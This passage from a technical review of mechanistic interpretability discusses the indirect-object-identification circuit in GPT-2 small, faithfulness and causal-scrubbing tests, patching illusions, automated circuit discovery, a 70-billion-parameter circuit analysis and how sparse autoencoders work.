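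In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how. This is unexpected, because the examples from Elhage and colleagues suggest that an induction head would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John". Knowing what a head does in one context is therefore not enough to predict how the model will use it in another.

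The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the *word* "John" or to avoid the *position* where it first appeared. To separate these signals, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names, a different order of names, or both. The logit differences were:

| Signal about the word | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
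| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal was enough to make the model prefer "John". A simple formula fits all six numbers fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × word

Here "position" is 1 or −1, and "word" is 1, 0 or −1. This is some of the best evidence in the paper because it shows which heads matter and what information they send.

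When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others attended to the names in different ways. The negative heads also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one of them began to support it. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this compensation is really repair. It swaps the outputs of two name movers between prompts at seven strengths, instead of only switching them off, and treats the other heads as possible counterweights. Whatever the cause, a researcher who ablated only the name movers could easily conclude that they didn't matter.

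### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) the average when everything outside circuit C is ablated. The ablation replaces activations with their averages over sentences that contain three different names.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

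Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every set of heads K in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that each solve the task. Either one would be perfectly faithful, but removing it from the model would do no harm because the other would still work. An explanation that covers only one of them is incomplete.

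Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, there should be some set K such that removing the head noticeably changes the score after K has been removed.

The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference. It failed the hardest test of completeness. The gap between the circuit and the full model was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain what the circuit was missing.

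They also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads and none of the backup or negative name movers. It was 0.1 away from the full model, closer than their main circuit, even though it was clearly less complete. So a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that researchers have found everything the model uses.

All of these tests also left the MLPs intact. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them except the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The MLPs therefore do something essential that the circuit doesn't explain.

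### How much the score depends on the test

The 87% depends on several choices that could reasonably have been different. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied those choices and repeated the test. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit outperformed the model rather than reproducing its performance. This version of the test arguably matches the original hypothesis best.

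Scores were generally lower when the replacement outputs came from a single other sentence instead of an average, or when every token position was ablated. They were higher when the subject's name came first. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives another example of a circuit outperforming the full model. When activations from altered sentences replaced the other heads' outputs, the 26-head circuit had a logit difference of 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full model.

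The scores also varied widely between sentences, which the averages did not show. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because its errors cancel out.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit has no single correct faithfulness score, because the ablation helps to define the task. Replacing outputs with their average over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting outputs to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also supply it.

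Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it on a random example. Removing the circuit should leave a model whose performance is unrelated to the full model's, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The IOI circuit failed all three tests. Circuits hand-written into small transformers passed all three, and an induction circuit from a toy model passed two.

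These tests are very strict. The IOI circuit did much better on an easier one, where it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness, so it seems to be a real but untidy approximation. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method developed at Redwood, tests both whether the right heads are present and whether the proposed explanation preserves behaviour.

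### Sentences that break the rule

If the model follows the rule "output the name that appears once", repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something to Mary. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect, so the extra length was not the cause.

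This correct prediction from the circuit is a good sign, but the researchers admitted that someone could have found these examples without it. *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t* points out that the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three-quarters of the sentences, although the rule would discard both names and leave no answer. Something the original account doesn't identify must be breaking the tie.

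The model also makes mistakes on ordinary sentences, and averages tend to hide them. The post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested all 9 million sentences that fit one order of the original templates. GPT-2 small failed for a noticeable fraction of the names, and "Lisa" was the worst. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own set of prompts, much lower than the original 99.3%, though the prompts and the scoring may differ. An explanation of why the model usually succeeds may not help much in understanding why it fails, and the failures matter more for safety. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem, using the IOI circuit as a case study.

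### The patching illusion

Patching a whole head can show that it carries useful information, but not which direction in its activations represents that information. Researchers can train a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can change the answer even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

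Their simplest example is a network with one input *x* and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for 5. The patch produces this result without changing the unit that carries the signal, because it uses variation in the first unit to activate the second.

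Makelov and colleagues then looked for the position signal in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes very little to the task.

| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
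| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP. Removing the part of that direction that has no influence on the MLP's output eliminated most of the effect, as the toy example would predict. The direction in the residual stream, where the signal should be according to the circuit, did far better.

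In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the method for training such directions, objected to calling this an illusion. They noted that the proposed test would also reject the *correct* direction in the toy network. Patching the third unit from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but removing the part of that direction with no effect on the output leaves only 1.8. They also argued that flipping 4% of answers was a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the logit difference by half is significant even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

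The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues also found a strong position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost none in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect only when someone intervenes. But anyone who wants to know how the model normally works has to distinguish such directions from the ones it uses without intervention, and a successful patch isn't enough to do that. In this case, researchers knew from the circuit where to expect the signal, which they wouldn't know for a behaviour nobody had studied.

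In their reply, Wu and colleagues also report that they couldn't flip the answer by patching a trained direction in any single head of layer 8. Leaving heads 6 and 10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, out of the patch weakened its effect the most, as expected from the circuit. But patching only those two flipped fewer than 20% of the answers, so the signal seems to be spread across more heads than the circuit includes.

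### Automating the search

Five months later, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output to the input. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from an altered sentence and measures how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

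On the IOI task, Wang and colleagues had already found by hand all the heads in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues display. On another task, which requires GPT-2 small to complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the algorithm failed with some settings, and its results depended heavily on the choice of altered sentences and measure of success.

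ACDC also automates only the search. People still have to choose a behaviour, write suitable sentences and work out what the remaining heads do. AI agents may be able to take over more of this, but the IOI circuit has become a poor test of whether they can, because an agent that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, with the main classes of heads and some of their numbers, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

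### Other tasks and other models

If every behaviour had its own circuit, a complete set of explanations could be as unwieldy as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for signs that circuits share parts. They first found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, where it differs slightly from the GPT-2 small version. For example, its negative name mover attends only to the second mention of the subject, while those in GPT-2 small attend to all the names.

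They then studied a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI. Both tasks involve detecting a repeated word and copying something from earlier in the text. The main difference was that the colour task used heads that direct attention towards the right answer, while the S-inhibition heads in IOI direct it away from the wrong one.

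GPT-2 medium was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task. Its inhibition heads were active but sent a confused signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because they used what they had learned from one task to decide what to change in another. It was still a proof of concept on two similar tasks, and the circuit for completing years shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

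Changing the wording of the IOI task has given mixed results. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 small reuses the circuit on altered prompts but adds further connections. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders and gets results that largely match the heads identified in the original study. It also finds subtle differences between sentences that mention Mary first and those that mention John first, two kinds of sentence that the original study had averaged together.

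The general algorithm seems more stable than the heads that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the algorithm stays the same during training and across model sizes, even when individual heads change roles, though larger models need more components. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the comparison to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 by looking for a few directions that determine which name a model gives a higher probability. These directions spanned 7 to 21 dimensions, a tiny part of each model's residual stream.

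*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers trained only on a simplified version of the task, with names and a few markers. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one layer with two heads is enough to solve such a version perfectly. GPT-2 small uses at least 26 heads for the natural version, probably in part because it has to handle varied sentences and uses the same heads for other things. A toy version of a task can therefore make a language model's solution look much simpler than it is.

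### What one sentence template can show

The IOI circuit is better evidence for the existence claim than the toy networks are. A model trained on ordinary text contained heads with distinct roles, and researchers could discover those roles, predict some of the model's mistakes and find similar mechanisms in other models. None of this was guaranteed, because GPT-2 small could have spread the task so thinly across its heads that no short description of it would be even roughly accurate.

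But the researchers chose a behaviour with a simple rule, and most of what language models do has no such rule. They explained one choice between two names, in 15 closely related templates, and did not explain the MLPs. Their account also falls short of Olah's standard of rebuilding a network by hand. The researchers identified which heads pass on which information but not how the weights do it, so nobody could write the weights of an S-inhibition head from their description.

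The result is even weaker evidence for the scaling claim. Five researchers produced this partial account of one narrow behaviour in a model orders of magnitude smaller than the best ones of 2022. Conmy, one of the five, wrote with colleagues that work of this kind had taken "considerable effort and intuition". ACDC made the heads easier to find, but much of the intuition had gone into working out what they did.

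## How much of a model's behaviour the explanations account for

Wang and colleagues' 87% figure measures how well the IOI heads perform when the other heads are ablated. It doesn't test the explanation of what those heads do, because each head kept its original weights and could use any information that reached it. A stricter test would also remove from inside the circuit any information that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then check whether the model still works.

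Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, describes a general test of this kind. Its results were less favourable than most earlier figures, and they started a debate about how much of a model's behaviour an explanation must cover to be useful for safety.

### How causal scrubbing works

A researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network. The diagram implies which activations can be swapped without hurting the network's performance. If a calculation gives the same result for two inputs, the matching part's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. For any part the diagram leaves out, the researcher can use its activation on a random input.

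Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether at least one of these is true, and neither the third number nor part C matters. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If A also depends on the second number, the 0 may cause an error. B's activation comes from another input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's comes from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every swap that the explanation permits in a single run.

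The result is usually a percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

A score of 100% means the swaps did not worsen the model's performance on average. The meaning of 0% depends on the baseline researchers choose. Scores can fall below 0% or above 100%.

Redwood Research preferred to swap in activations from other inputs rather than use zeros or averages, because swapped activations keep the usual range of values and lose only their connection with the right answer. For example, if one part of a network, M3, takes over the task of another part, M2, whenever M2 outputs zero, then setting M2 to zero would make it look useless. Swapping in an activation from the wrong input would show that the network relies on M2.

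### The induction story, tested

Redwood applied the method to a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads, and one in the first layer mostly attended to the previous token. The researchers measured the model's loss only on predictions that followed certain tokens, chosen because copying tends to help after them. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads an unrelated text and the rest of the model the correct one. An explanation of the induction heads therefore has to account for a difference of 0.053.

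The standard story makes one claim about each of the three things a head computes. The query depends only on the current token, the key only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and the value only on the token that the head attends to. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together. They also tried five refinements:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
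|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but only through attention patterns taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but for queries, three heads count as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
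| 5. As 4, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

A 35% recovery means the loss fell only from 0.213 to about 0.194. The query was the weakest part of the standard explanation. The second refinement helped because an induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in "Dursley". The fourth refinement covers three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies of a token look the same in the first layer, so attending to all of them has almost the same effect as attending to the current one.

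Each combined score is within two percentage points of the product of its three separate scores. For the standard story, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 36%. If errors compounded this way in longer circuits, a twenty-step explanation with each step 97% right would recover only about 54%.

Refinement 3 scored best, but it did so by leaving four of the eight first-layer heads untouched for queries and keys, without explaining what they do there. Treating everything as important would score 100% without explaining anything. Refinement 5 is more specific but messier. In "I've", for example, the tokeniser can split a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the previous-token head then skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers wrote a rule for quotation marks, full stops and a few short words, knowing it was partly wrong, and it added only three points.

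Despite these results, the weights do contain the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, and the heads attend where it predicts. But the mechanism leaves out much of what determines *when* a head copies. When the Redwood researchers asked some of the people who wrote the induction heads paper to guess the score, the guesses were roughly right, so these experts had apparently not thought the simple explanation was complete.

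### Brackets and the meaning of zero

The second test used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A balanced sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and never closes a bracket that isn't open. According to Redwood Research, two heads check whether the totals match and whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket, and a third checks whether the nesting depth ever goes below zero.

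This broad claim recovered 93%. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information reduced the score to 88%, adding one for the third head instead reduced it to 84%, and adding both reduced it to 72%. More specific explanations allow more swaps, and testing the final one combined activations from up to 51 different sequences in a single run.

The 72% score depends on the choice of baseline. Here 0% was the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the sequences, which is high because the network is extremely confident and its wrong answers are heavily penalised. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22. Ignoring the brackets and always predicting a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion, would give a loss of 0.573. Against that baseline, the scrubbed network would score about −113%. The researchers later said that they should have included this comparison. They still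 thought the explanation was meaningful, because they expected the scrubbed network's outputs to beat a constant guess once the outputs were corrected for overconfidence.

### Wrong explanations with perfect scores

A high score doesn't prove an explanation correct either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tested the method on artificial networks with known workings. The method worked well when the network added four digits one after another and the explanations differed only in the order of addition. In that case, the scrubbed loss rose with the number of steps an explanation got wrong.

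They then built a network that adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. A false explanation states that this last number doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

- Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1. This cancels the network's mistake, and the error is 0.
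- A quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The changes in error cancel out in the average, but looking at individual examples would reveal them. Such cancellation is more likely when the network itself performs badly, as language models do on many individual predictions.

Redwood Research had already listed other ways the method can mislead. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't show which of them a component detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Redwood suggested letting an opponent add whatever detail changed an explanation's score the most, so that nobody could gain by leaving out something important.

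Even a true explanation may be vague. The claim "this part sorts a list" will pass Redwood's test whichever sorting algorithm the network uses, because the test treats algorithms with the same outputs as equivalent. Some found the test too harsh. Redwood replied that anyone who claims some information doesn't matter is predicting that replacing it will do no harm.

### Would 99% be enough?

A year after causal scrubbing appeared, two of its developers, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, debated the value of this research with Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). They disagreed first about induction heads. Shlegeris denied that these exist, if the term means heads that are well explained by saying "they do induction". By his preferred measure, he thought researchers might have explained less than 1% of what is going on. Nanda called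 that "crazy low" and asked what would happen if ordinary code for strict induction replaced the heads. Shlegeris guessed that this would recover 10–20% of the loss, and Greenblatt thought that was about right given their causal scrubbing results.

Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. The head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, but Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing and Nanda had studied it across ordinary text rather than in one kind of sentence. Allowing the head to do only copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect. When they also restricted its queries to the information they thought it used, the figure fell to 30–40%. Nanda added that, as far as he knew, they had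 found no examples where the head mattered for another reason. Shlegeris replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation and that safety might require "many nines of reliability".

These percentages, like the earlier ones, are hard to compare because they answer different questions:

| Explanation | What counts as 0% | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | No preference between the two names | 15 sentence templates | 87% |
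| Induction, standard story | Induction heads run on another text | Tokens after which copying tends to help | 35% |
| Induction, replaced by code | Average output of the heads | Unspecified (a guess) | 10–20% |
| Copy suppression | Average output of the head | Ordinary text | 77%, or 30–40% |
| Bracket matching | Shuffled answers | Bracket sequences | 72–93% |

The choice of text probably explains part of the gap between 35% and 10–20%, since Redwood's score fell when the researchers included all tokens. The tests also differ in how much they replace, because the IOI test leaves the computation inside the circuit's heads intact, while the code would have to replace all of it. Shlegeris's 1% has no stated baseline, so it is better read as an expression of doubt than as a measurement.

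Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a whole language model would need to recover about 99% of the model's advantage over a predictor that knows only how common words or pairs of words are. Most of the reduction in loss during training comes from simple things such as grammar and common phrases, which small models also learn. On his rough figures, which he said he should double-check, GPT-4 would fall to the level of GPT-3.5 if it lost 2% of that advantage. An explanation that recovered 90% could therefore leave out everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 can't, including the abilities most likely to be dangerous.

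Nanda found this "a compelling point" but had two objections. He thought the safety-relevant difference between the models lay in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 doesn't, rather than in GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. He also doubted that even a good explanation could reach 99%. Models are probably big collections of dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways, and an ablation may do damage simply by creating activations that never normally occur in the model. Shlegeris asked why the damage shouldn't just mean the explanation was wrong.

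The first objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the lower percentages are good enough. If the important differences are concentrated in a few places, an average over all text can't show whether an explanation covers them. Researchers would need to look at those places directly. Shlegeris proposed doing this by choosing a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explaining how the large model does it, and using the explanation to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Nanda found the question interesting but wasn't very optimistic, and Greenblatt thought it would be much harder than anything the field had done.

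Nanda also conceded that it would be "very bad" if the unexplained half of a component's effect came from a different algorithm, and that any attempt to prove a model safe by listing all its features would probably require explaining something like 99.9%. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he had moved from hoping to reverse-engineer models fully to seeing mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many.

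Shlegeris also changed his mind more than once. A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, he wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. With scores as low as his team's, he found it plausible both that the explanations were good enough for safety work and that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless". He wanted researchers to judge explanations by what people could do with them, such as finding inputs that make a model fail.

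By January 2024 Shlegeris was more pessimistic. He believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and that nobody was going to, so he considered measures of faithfulness unimportant. He was glad that the results had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability, and wished Redwood had never started working on it. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under a similar test. That supports Shlegeris's distinction between toy and non-toy models, but his belief that better explanations are infeasible is a forecast based on a few attempts.

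### Recovering a hidden rule

All the explanations above were for tasks the researchers had picked themselves. Casper argued in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that this cherry-picking could make the field look more capable than it was. In February 2023 he had invented two rules, trained a small network on each, and challenged others to work out the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within a few months. They spent about 24 working hours on the main solution to each, and a few more days on tests and writing.

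The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes with about 96% accuracy. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer responded to images resembling a particular "1", 31 responded to images resembling its negative, and 121 did nothing. The network put an image in class 1 if either group was active enough. Disabling the first group reduced accuracy to chance on images that looked like the "1" but hardly affected accuracy on those that looked like the negative. Disabling the second group had the opposite effect. Under causal scrubbing, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

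Casper's rule had put images in class 1 if their total pixel-by-pixel difference from that "1" was either small or large. The solvers had instead multiplied each image by the "1" minus a uniform grey and added up the result. These are almost the same rule. If *x* is a pixel of the image and *c* is the matching pixel of the "1", and *c* is either 0 or 1, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)

so a large value on one measure is a small value on the other. Casper called the solution a clear win. He did regret having published the "1" as a hint, because it let one person find the rule without looking inside the network at all. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had used the hint too, though Casper was confident that they would have succeeded without it.

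The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. Casper's rule was an arbitrary mixture of squares, square roots, remainders and thresholds. In a follow-up post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reported that the network had mostly memorised the shapes the rule produces on a 113-by-113 grid and filled in the gaps, rather than learning the rule itself. Two directions in the residual stream each acted as a filter over the grid, and the MLP put a pair in class 1 if it passed both filters. With every swap this explanation allows, the network was still right about 94% of the time, compared with 98.6% normally.

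The solvers couldn't recover the rule and argued that doing so would be intractable. They didn't consider this a failure, since they had set out to understand the network and the rule wouldn't have helped them predict the network's behaviour. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He worried that the modular-addition result had encouraged people to expect neat programs inside networks, when many networks may only interpolate between examples. He also noted that nobody had explained why this network made mistakes only near curved boundaries.

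The challenges are good evidence that interpretability can succeed on tasks the researchers didn't choose, at least in tiny networks. But their scores are not comparable with loss recovered. With two classes of about equal size, as in the first challenge, guessing would match about half of the answers, so a score of 94% is 88% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

### More than one correct explanation

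Another group later analysed Casper's transformer and described the same process fairly differently. This may not mean that either group made a mistake. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards in mechanistic interpretability. They used networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation.

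Researchers have tested two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour, and neither gave a unique answer. The first, which Wang and colleagues used, is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts mean. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that carries it out. Different algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit several parts of it.

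Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. It matters more to an auditor who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can predict different outputs for the next one. Scheurer and colleagues had warned that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

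The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to define a full explanation more precisely. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines explaining a trained network as deriving an estimate of its loss from its internal structure. In practice, ARC compares the accuracy of that estimate with the accuracy of one made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. An explanation fails this test if the random inputs give a better estimate, which is less open to dispute than a percentage of behaviour explained. AlgZoo is a collection of networks that nobody had yet explained to this standard, even though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the network that learned modular addition.

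## Carrying the methods to large models

A full explanation of a model with billions of parameters is a long way off, but the scaling claim requires only that finding understandable structure stays manageable as models grow. Researchers tested this claim on a large model six months after the modular-addition result.

### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

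The researchers chose this task because smaller models couldn't do it. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It reached 32% when they scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, so it could identify some of the right answers but couldn't connect them to their letters. The full-sized model picked the right letter 68% of the time. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla connects an answer to its letter, on six topics where it does well, and not how it works out the answer.

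Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,200 components counting each MLP as one. Patching all of them separately would take a lot of computation. But every component adds its output to the residual stream, so one run on a prompt is enough to calculate how much each directly contributes to the logits. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) provided 80% of the total positive contribution, and they patched only these. Copying the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first.

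The heads seem to work in three steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and bring back information about it.
2. This information enters the queries of the "correct letter" heads, which then attend to the letter in front of that answer.
3. The correct letter heads raise the logit of that letter, and later "amplification" heads may strengthen the result.

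This resembles the circuit in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads direct the attention of the name mover heads. But the researchers had not confirmed every connection, and other important components seemed much less general. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whichever answer was right, and most of the 13 MLPs helped with only one or two letters.

The researchers had less success working out what the correct letter heads respond to. On ordinary questions, they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron in this space, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right answer. The researchers guessed that the corners stood for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on.

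That explanation is incomplete, because the compressed heads worked less well with other labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction to the question made little difference, but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute. The corner for B apparently represents partly "second item" and partly "the letter B". The researchers wrote a few lines of code to describe a head, but considered the names in the code correct only "to a first approximation". They couldn't use it to predict what would happen with labels like 1, 2, C and D.

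The methods for finding important components worked on a model hundreds of times larger, and the one that took the least compute needed only one run per prompt. The methods for explaining what those components represent gave an answer about as incomplete as the one for induction heads. Lieberum and colleagues also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. They described their results as noisy and sometimes contradictory, and called for more automation because the work was so laborious.

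### How a sparse autoencoder works

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit and left the neurons inside it for later work. Most researchers then believed that superposition made those neurons hard to interpret. To address this, much of the field had chosen sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find a larger set of sparsely active directions.

Suppose *x* is a vector of activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The autoencoder computes

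f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)
x′ = W_dec f + c

The list *f* has many more entries than *x*, and each entry is the activation of one feature. Column *i* of W_dec is the direction that feature *i* stands for, and *b* and *c* are constants. In the simplest version, every direction has a length of 1 and training minimises

L = |x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, train the autoencoder on the activations, and label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

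The penalty makes activations too small. If *x* is exactly one unit along a feature's direction, *f* should be 1, but the loss is lowest at 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 0.9. The penalty can also change which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose two properties have directions at right angles and are both present with a strength of 1. Representing them with separate features adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for the combination, pointing halfway between them, would have an activation of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ. If the properties often occur together, the autoencoder may give the combination its own feature, even if the model always handles them separately.

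In practice, a feature is whatever direction the autoencoder learns, which depends on the model, the penalty, and how many features the researchers allow. One later dictionary (a learned set of features) had three features active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. This is a looser meaning of "feature" than in the toy models, where researchers chose the features and could check whether the network represented them.

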